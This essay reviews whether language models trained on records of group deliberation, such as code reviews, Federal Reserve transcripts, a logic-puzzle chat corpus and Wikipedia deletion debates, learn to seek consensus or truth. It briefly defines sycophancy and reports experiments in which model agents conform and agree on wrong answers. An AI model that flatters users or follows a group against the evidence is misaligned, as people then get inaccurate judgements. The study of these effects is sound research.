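# Whether language models trained on records of group deliberation learn to seek consensus or truth

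## What group records contain and what a model can learn from them

A deliberation record is a written record of several people discussing a question and trying to reach a decision. Examples include meeting transcripts, peer reviews of scientific papers, the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors argue over an article, and the threads where programmers check one another's code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include such records.

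Records of group deliberation are attractive training material because they include the objections and changes of mind that came before a conclusion, while most published writing gives only the conclusion. But each record ends with the group's conclusion, which may be wrong. A model trained on these records could learn to seek either consensus or ground truth. Consensus means that the members of a group give the same final answer, whether or not it is correct. Ground truth is an answer that logic, a test run or a later check supports, whatever the group decided.

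Suppose a contributor to a payment program proposes removing a lock, which makes requests wait their turn, to make the program faster. A newcomer objects that two withdrawals arriving at the same moment could both read the old balance, and the account would pay out twice. The senior maintainer, who decides what goes into the program, replies that the team has run without such locks for years. Two more reviewers agree with the maintainer. The team makes the change, and three weeks later a customer reports a double payout.

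A model could learn from this invented thread to find the answer by tracing what happens when two requests overlap, which reveals the fault. It could also learn to predict the verdict, since changes with three approvals and one objection usually go in. It could learn how to win, because the maintainer ended the argument with an appeal to years of smooth running, which evidently works on this audience even though it didn't answer the objection. Or it could learn to follow senior people, in which case the objection would have counted if the maintainer had made it.

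Most threads are consistent with all four habits, because when the senior people are right and the group follows them, each habit leads to the same last line. Only threads that went wrong can distinguish the habits, and those are seldom labeled as wrong.

Researchers also use several terms for going along with others, and they test for each differently. The two late approvals in the thread are probably herding, in which later speakers follow earlier ones, so their judgements are no longer independent. A model that joins as a fifth reviewer and approves because the others did shows conformity, which Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s made famous in people. Experimenters test for status deference by putting the maintainer's name on the objection, without changing its words, and checking whether the model gives it more weight. Sycophancy is telling users what they hope to hear instead of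 what is accurate, as when a model tells the contributor chatting with it that a flawed change looks fine.

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons why people herd. They may think that others have better information, or they may feel uncomfortable acting against the crowd. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this discomfort, but its training text includes sentences written by people who felt it.

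### What imitation teaches

Developers train a model in stages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Many developers then add a shorter stage on selected material. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, this "midtraining" used 100 billion tokens from a newly assembled pool.

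The measure of success in pre-training is a loss, a number that training pushes down. For a text of T tokens, and a model with internal settings θ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, regardless of whether it was true.

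Now fix one context, and let q be the distribution of continuations that follow it in the data and p the model's distribution. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy, H(q), depends only on the data, so training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. The best possible model by this measure therefore reproduces the distribution of what people say in that context, including their errors.

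Pre-training can penalise a model for predicting the correct decision when the group usually made the wrong one. Suppose a hundred review threads look alike up to the decision, eighty end in "merge" and twenty in "reject", and all hundred changes are faulty. A model that gives "merge" a probability of 0.8 and "reject" 0.2 has an average loss at that token of 0.50 (in natural logarithms). A model that detects the fault and gives "reject" 0.9 and "merge" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.86, so pre-training will push its probability of "merge" back toward 0.8.

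Learning what is true still helps a model predict other texts. The same collection may hold both the review thread and the bug report from three weeks later. A model can predict the end of the thread well by tracking who is senior and where the discussion is heading, but it can predict the bug report better by working out whether two withdrawals can overlap. A model that tracks both what the group will say and what the code will do can therefore achieve a lower loss over the two texts than a model that tracks only one.

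If a model can produce both the verdict and the fault, the prompt can determine which it gives. A prompt that reads like the middle of a review thread elicits the verdict, and one that reads like an incident report elicits the fault. Later training can also make one of the two the default. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns by imitation, but from example responses that developers have chosen. Preference training moves the model toward responses that people, or a scoring model standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the payment thread, a developer could reward a review that a test run confirms, one that matches the maintainer's decision, or one that the contributor likes. Each choice would train a different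 reviewer from the same base model.

The argument for separate representations shows only that they are possible. Many deliberation records contain nothing like a bug report, because a committee decides, the minutes end, and nobody returns to the question. In those cases, the pressure to work out the truth has to come from other texts on the same subject. A small model may also need little computation to track where a discussion is heading but much more to work out how the code behaves.

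### Five judges, or one judge five times

The accuracy of a group's verdict depends on how the group reached it. If five judges each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all five are right (0.168), exactly four are right (0.360) and exactly three are right (0.309). If four of the judges instead copy whoever speaks first, the group is right only when the first speaker is right, which is 70% of the time, the same as for a single judge.

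The gain in the independent case is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. If voters are correct independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, then the probability that a majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

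A transcript in which five people agree may not show whether they judged independently or copied one another. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous in only 17% of cases, but when they are, they are right 98.6% of the time. Copying judges are always unanimous and right 70% of the time. In an even mix of the two kinds of group, a unanimous verdict is right about 74% of the time, while the majority in a split vote is right about 81% of the time, because only the independent groups split. A model that learned from such a collection to treat unanimity as a sign of a safe answer would favor the less reliable verdicts.

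Voters can also lose independence without copying one another. Secret ballots do not prevent this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the same witness, textbook or hot room can influence every voter. If all the reviewers of the payment program had read the same mistaken documentation, they could all be wrong without having talked to each other. The theorem can be revised to require only that votes be independent given these shared causes, but its competence premise then fails in cases where the evidence is misleading, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) start from weaker premises and prove the more modest result that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

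*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on how little it takes to make people's judgments less independent. In Zurich, 144 students sat in separate cubicles, in twelve sessions of twelve, and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006 (198). They answered each question five times. Between rounds, depending on the condition, they saw the group's average, everyone's full series of estimates, or nothing. They were paid only for closeness to the truth and could not talk, so they had no reward for agreeing and no leader to please.

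The estimates within each group converged sharply anyway, but the error of the group's aggregate answer did not fall significantly. The true value also lay farther from the middle of the range of answers than in the control condition, so an observer had to include about one more person on each side to enclose it. The students who saw others' estimates grew more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity in which the average individual error equals the group's error plus the diversity of its answers. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual has moved closer to the truth, so following the others was sensible for each student. But anyone who later treats twelve similar answers as twelve separate pieces of evidence will overestimate how much evidence there is, and a language model trained on those answers makes the same mistake.

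Later work disputes how general the harm is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) recalls earlier findings that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy, and treats the Zurich result as a surprise. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces earlier experimental results in a simulation and calls the question of whether influence helps or harms ill-defined, because the answer depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, come to a similar view after reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people. They also find that the effect depends on how far influence is concentrated in a few members. This seems right, and it means we can't simply give less weight to every verdict that followed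 discussion, since some discussions pool what people know. But a reader can't tell from the agreement in a transcript how many independent judgements lie behind it.

### Which records are in the training data

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what the training data contains. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) complain in *Dolma* that developers of commercial models rarely describe their data in detail, and that even open models are often released without it. The place to look for group records is therefore the open collections of training data.

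The clearest case is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. Kandpal and colleagues assembled it and used it to train two models called Comma. The collection includes several kinds of deliberation record. The table gives their weight in the one-trillion-token mix for the smaller training run, counting repeats, because the run went through each of these sources six times.

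| Source | What makes up one document | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites | A question with its answers and all comments | 134.6 billion | 13.5% |
| Wikimedia wikis, articles and talk pages together | The latest version of a page | 86.1 billion | 8.6% |
| GitHub, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) | A thread of comments, without those from bots | 60.6 billion | 6.1% |
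| Hansard, the record of the UK's parliamentary debates | A complete session | 14.4 billion | 1.4% |
| Ubuntu IRC, chat about the Ubuntu operating system | One channel's messages for one day | 7.9 billion | 0.8% |

Small editorial choices in these records affect what a model can learn. In the Stack Exchange documents, the answer that the questioner accepted always comes first and the others follow in order of votes, so a model can learn to identify the accepted answer from its position alone. An IRC document stops at the end of the day, whether or not the participants had settled their question. The final phase of training, a "cool-down" on about 38 billion tokens of high-quality text, left out the GitHub threads, Hansard and the chat logs. Stack Exchange and the wikis each supplied about 15% of that text.

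Other open collections contain less identifiable deliberation. Soldaini and colleagues describe Dolma as a three-trillion-token mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic material. Only the social media consists mainly of people answering one another. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pre-training mix of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has seven parts: filtered web pages, two sets of academic papers, mathematical web pages, proofs and mathematical code, Wikipedia with Wikibooks, and program code. None of the seven is a collection of chat logs or parliamentary debates, though the web pages may well include an unknown number of forum threads.

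Workplace conversation entered the open collections early. The Pile, an older corpus, included Ubuntu chat logs and Enron emails that investigators of the company's accounting had made public. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the emails are valuable because the other sources contain hardly any email.

By 2026 companies were selling such archives as AI training data. Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* reports that Shanna Johnson, who was closing the transcription company cielo24, sold thirteen years of its Slack messages, emails and work tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars" through SimpleClosure, a startup that helps companies shut down. Most of SimpleClosure's nearly 100 deals over the preceding year brought the seller less, between $10,000 and $100,000, according to Forbes figures cited in Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. By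 October its marketplace had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Brokers also write to companies that are still in business. The pitches that WIRED reviewed offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

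The largest known sale of workplace records is from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) reports that Google bid $10 million at the bankruptcy auction for roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Teams chat messages, and that the sale still needed the judge's approval in November. An outside firm must first remove names, email addresses and other identifying details, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026). This gives the staff some protection, but it would also remove one of the clearest signals of rank from the text, although a manager's tone and habit of having the last word would remain.

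Buyers may want these archives for uses other than imitation. Gizmodo describes "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces built from real company data, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Some office records also include evidence of whether the group's conclusion was right. In an example from 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a ticket records that an employee cannot log in, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub holds the code change. A developer with all four records could reward a model for finding the cause that the repair confirmed. With only the Slack discussion, the obvious target is the conclusion the engineers agreed on. Outsiders cannot tell which of these the buyers do, and no company has released tests comparing such data with the alternatives, as Newsroom America notes.

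### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about what models learn from group records rest on evidence of three kinds, and writers often slide from one to another.

Some studies examine the records themselves, and can count how often a group's verdict survived a later check or how often the senior person prevailed. These counts show what a model could imitate, but not whether it does. Hansard makes up 1.4% of Comma's main training mix, and the habits of argument in the other 98.6% could offset any that Comma might learn from Hansard.

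Training experiments address that directly. An experimenter trains copies of one model on different records, or on the same records with different rewards, and compares the results. Kandpal and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a separate small model on each sufficiently large source in their corpus. But they wanted to find good weights for mixing the sources, and they tested the models on general knowledge and common sense. They did not test whether a model trained on pull requests was more likely to side with a maintainer.

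The large remaining body of evidence comes from tests of finished models whose training data is unknown. Such a test can show that a model gives way to a majority or favours a famous name, but not where the habit came from. If a commercial chatbot sides with the maintainer in the payment thread, it may have been trained on too many similar threads, or raters may have preferred the confident answer during preference training. The test transcript would look the same in either case.

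## Meetings and small groups: a central bank committee and a logic puzzle

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Its nineteen members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, and members believed that no word-for-word record survived. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most of them learned that typed transcripts had been kept in an archive. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and from November members assumed that the public would eventually read every word they said.

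The archive therefore records the same people speaking first in what they thought was private and then for publication. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used the change to test two predictions from the economics of careers. The first, called discipline, is that members who want a reputation for expertise should prepare harder when outsiders can check their work. The second, conformity, is that they should avoid standing out, because being wrong alone is worse than being wrong with others. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, feared something like conformity when he told Congress that published transcripts would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Both effects should be strongest among newcomers, because outsiders know least about them.

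The meetings have two main parts. In the discussion of the economy, members give views they have mostly prepared, and the chair says little. In the discussion of policy, the chair opens with a preferred interest rate and the others respond. Hansen and colleagues counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers in each part. They measured content with latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur together ("topics") and estimates how much of a speech belongs to each topic.

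To measure dissent, Hansen and colleagues used earlier work by the economist Ellen Meade, who had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and coded 1,205 positions by whether the member agreed with Greenspan, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. They fitted a model that predicts her codes from the topics of a speech, and used it to estimate the probability that a member voiced no dissent.

After 1993 the policy discussion became more like a series of speeches. Members used 30% more words in 16% fewer statements, asked 29% fewer questions and cited 45% more numbers. Some of this may be an artefact, because the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed short interjections. Changes in the economy over those years may also explain part of the difference.

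Comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings avoids most of these problems. The figures here show how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with twenty more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% and they covered a wider range of topics, which looks like preparation. In the policy discussion they again cited more numbers, but their statements fell by 34% and their questions by 52%, and they kept to fewer topics. Their estimated probability of voicing no dissent rose by 3.5%.

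The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for preparation. The change in dissent is small and depends on the fitted model. With Meade's codes, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The drop in questions is much larger, though a member who has brought a speech to read may also ask fewer questions. A placebo test that dated the change to October 1990 found almost no effect, so newcomers and veterans were probably not already diverging before the real change.

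Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers gained influence over both the committee and Greenspan after 1993, and the researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. But members can take up a colleague's topic without accepting the argument, and the study does not test whether the interest-rate decisions got better, because it has no ground truth to compare them with.

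A model that learned to predict the committee's votes from these transcripts would be learning from votes that overstate agreement and transcripts that leave out some of the persuasion. The formal votes were close to unanimous, but Meade found substantially more dissent in what members said. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that the discussion "could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote". He also recalled that the chair would visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning.

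The FOMC study is also relevant to choosing training records. Participants in parliamentary debates, GitHub threads and Stack Exchange discussions knew that strangers would read their words. The Slack archives that failed companies now sell are closer to the FOMC's meetings before 1993, when members did not expect the public to read what they said. If the same pattern holds, these private archives will contain more questions and half-formed objections, and less prepared argument, than the public records.

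### Who moves a group of citizens

Senior people often talk more, so a model could easily learn to treat speaking time as a sign of who will prevail. Two studies tested whether speaking time predicts who prevails, using the online event Shaping Our Future. In May 2021, more than 600 young Americans discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality in groups of about ten, and gave their opinions before and after.

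Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, studied social advantage, defined as being male, White or more educated. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants and those educated beyond college level also spoke longer than their counterparts. Yet groups did not reliably move toward the views their advantaged members had held beforehand. Depending on how Kim defined advantage, a group's average opinion on an issue moved that way in 48% to 58% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

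This is weaker evidence against status effects than it may seem. Most participants were students, so they differed little in status, and they could also rely on briefing papers and sessions with experts. Kim also did not hold the content of the arguments fixed, which a test of status deference must do. An earlier experiment that Kim cites did hold it fixed, and found that identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who appeared to be a woman.

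What people said predicted the outcome better than who they were. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the same event for support or opposition, for how well the speaker justified the position, and for novelty. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, even after the authors adjusted for members' earlier views. The link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. Novelty made no comparable difference. Members who had not spoken on the topic also moved, though slightly less. The study is observational, so something else, such as a persuasive expert session, could have prompted both the supportive statements and the shift.

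Goyal and colleagues offer a further argument that deliberation is more than conformity. If everyone drifted toward the average, people would keep their rank order, and the strongest supporter at the start would still be the strongest at the end. In two larger events with control groups, ranks changed more among people who deliberated than among controls who retook the survey, on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. I don't think this settles much, because they rank all participants in an event together, while the discussions take place in separate rooms. Suppose two participants both start at 5 on a ten-point scale, one in a room that averages 3 and the other in a room that averages 7. If each drifts toward their room's average, one ends up below the other, and the ranking changes even though nobody has weighed an argument.

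### A puzzle with a right answer

Nobody can mark an opinion on a wealth tax as correct, so these studies cannot distinguish a group that found the truth from one that merely agreed. Researchers would need records of people discussing a question with a known answer, and such records are rare. *What makes you change your mind?* (2022) found only two that suited its purposes, and one of them, from a game of guessing where a photograph was taken, is not public.

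The public dataset is DeliData (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), built from 500 online groups attempting the Wason card selection task. For example, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that all cards with a vowel on one side have an even number on the other.

Most people choose A and 4, but the answer is A and 7. An odd number on the back of the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. The rule doesn't apply to consonants, so the K can't break it. The 4 can't break it either, because a vowel on its back would fit the rule and a consonant wouldn't matter.

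The usual mistake is to pick the two kinds of card that the rule mentions. Karadzhov and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, since people look for cases that fit the rule. Participants, nearly all of them paid crowd workers, first answered alone, then talked in a text chat for about five minutes and answered again, with a one-dollar bonus for getting it right. The share who chose the correct pair rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% after it.

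Discussion sometimes produced the correct answer in groups where nobody had started with it. These made up 43.8% of the groups in which at least one member was right at the end. When exactly one member started with the correct answer, that person convinced at least one other in 35% of discussions. In 4% of all the dialogues, the group talked a correct member out of the answer.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber use their argumentative theory of reasoning to explain why people do badly on the puzzle alone and well in groups. They argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. Somebody working alone finds a reason for the first answer that comes to mind and stops, because nobody is there to object. In a group, a person who picked A and 7 can ask the others what turning over the 4 would show. People put little effort into criticizing their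 own arguments but are fairly good at criticizing other people's, so the better argument tends to spread if somebody makes it and the others can check it.

The transcripts fit this account. Groups that discovered the answer devoted more of their remarks to reasons (43.8% against 37.8%) and to prompting one another (17.3% against 14.4%) than groups where somebody knew it at the start, and fewer to proposing solutions. Karadzhov and colleagues had no comparison group that spent the extra minutes thinking alone, so part of the gain may come from reconsidering the puzzle. However, reconsidering would not explain why groups of three or more improved more than pairs did (0.139 against 0.096 on a scale that gives partial credit).

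Although discussion helped, two thirds of the final answers in DeliData are wrong, so it would be a poor source of correct answers for a model that learns by imitation. Annotators also labeled 2,048 remarks as agreement and only 111 as disagreement, although they labeled any objection that came with a reason as reasoning instead. A model could learn from this that the normal reply to a proposed pair of cards is to accept it.

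The outward features of a conversation help only modestly in telling good discussions from bad ones. Karadzhov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a group had improved, using features such as the number of messages, the sequence of remark types and whether one person dominated. Given one group that improved and one that did not, the best version ranked them correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

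### Replaying the groups with language models

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replaced each person in 100 DeliData groups with a model. Each agent received the four cards, the rule and the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion, and was told to reason from that answer and defend it. The agents then took turns speaking or passing, and gave final answers. None saw the correct answer or anything the real group had said.

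The agents had to start from human answers because current models solve this puzzle far more often than people do. If they had started from their own answers, they would have done better than the human groups for reasons unrelated to discussion. Shao ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, in both an ordinary chat mode and a mode that reasons at length before answering. He registered the plan in advance and kept the 100 groups separate from the 400 he used to tune the set-up.

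The agents agreed far more often than the people, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as agreement. DeliData records each participant's latest selection, so someone who leaves in the first minute still has an answer at the end, and one such answer can keep a group from being unanimous. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, which probably explains why Shao counts 1,974 participants in the corpus and Karadzhov and colleagues count 1,579, or 80% as many. When everyone's latest selection counts, 24% of the human groups reached full consensus. The figure rises to 52% if only submitted answers count, and to 57% if participants who never posted are left out.

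The agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 groups in which every human spoke. Of those groups, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the registered comparison, over all 100 groups, gave larger gaps, and counting only submitted answers gave nearly the same ones. The 45 groups were smaller than average, and the agents had to give a final answer while the people did not. I doubt that either fact could explain a gap of 34 points or more.

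The agents' agreement would be welcome if they had chosen the right cards. The table splits the unanimous groups into those that answered correctly and those that didn't. The human row uses the strict 24% count. Qwen3-14B is a smaller open model that Shao ran as a check.

| Groups | Agreed on the right cards | Agreed on wrong cards | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.0% | 13.0% | 46% |
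| DeepSeek, chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% | 88% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 42.0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek, chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% | 25% |

The reasoning mode looks excellent on the standard puzzle, but the Wason task is one of the best-known puzzles in psychology, and a model may simply recognise it. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, keeping the logic the same. The reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The new wording is less natural, which may have made the puzzle harder as well as less familiar. Even so, unanimous answers, which had been reliable on the standard puzzle, were usually wrong on the new one.

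To test whether the agents were persuading one another or copies of one model were just making the same choices, Shao reran the standard puzzle with each agent unable to see the others' messages. In chat mode, full consensus fell from 87.0% to 31.0% of groups, so most of the agreement came from the exchange. Seeing the messages roughly doubled agreement on the right cards, from 26.3% to 55.0% of groups, and raised agreement on wrong cards nearly sevenfold, from 4.7% to 32.0%.

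In reasoning mode, 91.0% of groups reached consensus without the agents seeing any messages, always on the right cards. When the agents could see messages, every group reached consensus, but 11.7% of the groups agreed on the wrong cards. Most of this consensus is one solver giving the same answer several times rather than conformity, as with the reviewers who had all read the same documentation.

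Shao did not hide the messages on the reworded puzzle, where the question matters most, so the 74.0% might reflect an error that each agent would have made alone, or a few confident mistakes that spread. Experiments that script the peers' answers can isolate group pressure more cleanly.

The changes of mind during the discussions don't settle the question either. In reasoning mode on the standard puzzle, 85.6% of them were toward the correct cards and 37.5% were toward the majority's choice. In chat mode, the figures were 54.8% and 40.5%. A change can count as both when the majority is already right.

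The instructions to the agents also affected how often they agreed. The chat agents reached consensus in 98.7% of groups when they were not asked to defend their starting answers, and in 81.7% when they were. Reminding the agents of their starting answers at every turn, as Shao did in the main runs, raised this slightly to 86.0%. Even with the reminders, only 34.6% of the chat agents and 17.1% of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answers throughout. Letting every discussion run to its full length, instead of stopping at agreement, made almost no difference.

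On a question without a correct answer, the agents erred in the opposite direction and converged less than people did. Shao replayed a classroom discussion among twenty Japanese students about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The students who had looked for jobs and those who had not began far apart and largely converged. The agents closed about a third as much of the distance as the students did in two of the three set-ups, and 64% as much in the third. Five groups are too few to establish anything, but they count against the idea that language models converge whatever the subject.

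Shao's main results come from testing one model in two modes on one logic puzzle, with a smaller model as a check. They are good evidence that prompted agents are a poor substitute for a human group. They are much weaker evidence about what models learn from deliberation records, because Shao did not train any models and DeepSeek's training data is unknown. The agents also played assigned roles, so some of their readiness to agree may come from how the prompt set up the conversation.

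### Training on the transcripts

Some researchers have trained models on DeliData to label conversations rather than to solve the puzzle. Karadzhov and colleagues trained a classifier that sorts remarks into those that prompt discussion, those that contribute to it, and small talk, with 87% accuracy. *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* (2024) addresses the task of clustering the interventions in a discussion, using 300 of the groups for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. A model could do either task perfectly without working out which cards to turn.

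Karadzhov and colleagues also tried to produce useful questions for a group to consider. They compared the question a participant had asked with one retrieved from a similar conversation, one picked at random from other groups' questions of the same type, and one written by DialoGPT, an early conversational model used without modification. People ranked DialoGPT's questions last, well below the random ones. This result reflects the models of 2021, and current models would surely do better.

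DeliData would allow a more direct experiment, because it holds both the members' final choices and the correct answer for every group. A researcher could train one copy of a model to predict the members' final choices and reward another for choosing the correct cards, then compare how each behaves in a new discussion. The corpus has about 120,000 words, which is tiny for pre-training but enough for a small fine-tuning study. Its main weakness is that the correct answer, the vowel and the odd number, is the same in all 500 groups. A model rewarded for correctness could memorise that answer and ignore the discussion, so the test would have to use different puzzles from the training.

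## Wikipedia talk pages and deletion debates

Unlike the central bankers and the puzzle-solvers, Wikipedia's editors argue under a rule that whatever an article states must be verifiable, meaning that a reader could check it in a reliable published source. The policy long summarized this rule as "verifiability, not truth". For example, an editor who watched a bridge open in 1931 cannot correct an article from memory if every published history gives 1932.

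A companion rule, the neutral point of view, requires articles to represent "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources", as quoted in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025). Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, whatever the editors think of it.

Editors therefore settle what the sources support, and only indirectly what is true. This gives them a check outside the group, but the check fails where the sources are wrong or missing. When Donna Strickland won a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, she had no Wikipedia article, although the two men who shared the prize had had articles since 2005. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) recounts that editors had drafted a biography, but it stayed unpublished because she did not seem notable enough. Journalists wrote about her work on lasers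 after the prize, though the work itself had not changed.

Arguments on talk pages often run for years without a formal decision. Researchers comparing discussions with their outcomes have mostly used deletion debates instead, which end in a recorded verdict. These debates are stored in a separate administrative area of the site, so a training set of only articles and talk pages would omit them.

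### How a deletion debate runs

*Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) describes how Wikipedia editors decide whether to delete an article. An editor nominates the article and gives a reason for deleting it. Anyone may add signed and dated comments for at least seven days. Most voters open with a word in bold, usually Keep or Delete and sometimes Merge or Redirect, and then give a reason, often with a link to a policy. An administrator, an experienced editor elected by other editors, then closes the debate. The administrator is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes, and the article stays if there is no consensus.

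Most debates are about whether the subject is notable. Wikipedia considers a person notable if several reliable, independent sources have covered them in some depth. In a debate about the article "Missed Call", the nominator objected that the main claims had no references. One voter called it "Just a junk article, not notable", which states a conclusion without support. Another voter had added links to the article and asked the others to look again. After eight votes and thirteen comments, the administrator kept the article.

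Administrators sided with the majority in 94.8% of the debates that Mayfield and Black analysed, excluding ties. They almost never overruled a Delete majority of two or more votes or a Keep majority of four or more. A model can therefore predict the verdict very well without understanding any of the reasons. This doesn't prove that administrators merely count votes, since voters who know the policies will often reach the verdict that a careful administrator would have reached alone.

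### What the models learned to predict

Mayfield and Black collected more than 400,000 deletion debates from 2005 to 2018 and trained a classifier on a random sample of about 20,000. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each comment into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each debate, and fitted a simple statistical model that predicted whether the article would be deleted or kept. Guessing "delete" every time would have been right in 74.0% of cases. The classifier was right in 85.8% of cases when the bolded votes were hidden and 93.5% when they were included.

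The classifier whose input included the votes relied mostly on counting them. Mayfield and Black report that it did not perform significantly better than one given only the votes. In their data, 7.6% of debates were ties, and administrators deleted the article in 66.9% of those. In the other debates, the outcome matched the majority 94.8% of the time. A simple rule that follows the majority and treats every tie as a deletion would therefore be right about 92.7% of the time (0.924 × 0.948 + 0.076 × 0.669).

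With the votes hidden, the classifier probably relied on phrasing. A version that recorded which words appeared but not their order still reached 84.2%. In a companion paper, *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment*, Mayfield and Black (2019) tried to recover single hidden votes from the reasons that voters gave. BERT was right in 82.0% of cases and the word list in 81.8%. Arguments about evidence often depend on word order, since "the newspaper cites the blog" and "the blog cites the newspaper" contain the same words but describe different sources. A method that cannot tell these apart is more likely to be picking up which side each commenter is on, and averaging the comments then gives something close to a vote count. Neither version had access to the article or its sources, so neither could check whether a commenter described them correctly.

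Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, looked more directly at what such models use. They gathered 437,770 English comments that cite a policy, with 8,637 in German and 930 in Turkish. They removed both the vote and the policy link from each comment and trained models to predict them. On English comments, the best models named the right policy 77% of the time, against 55% for always guessing the most common one. For the voter's stance they reached an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.19 for the same kind of guess. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's predictions of a label were right with how many cases of that label it found.)

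Kaffee and colleagues found that the phrases that had driven the predictions were mostly rewordings of the vote itself, such as "not enough" for Delete. A person familiar with Wikipedia labelled 100 of the comments and matched 88% of the stances but only 55% of the policies. Many policies overlap, so the models probably scored better than this person on policies because they had seen many examples of which ones editors habitually cite, not because they better understood the reasons.

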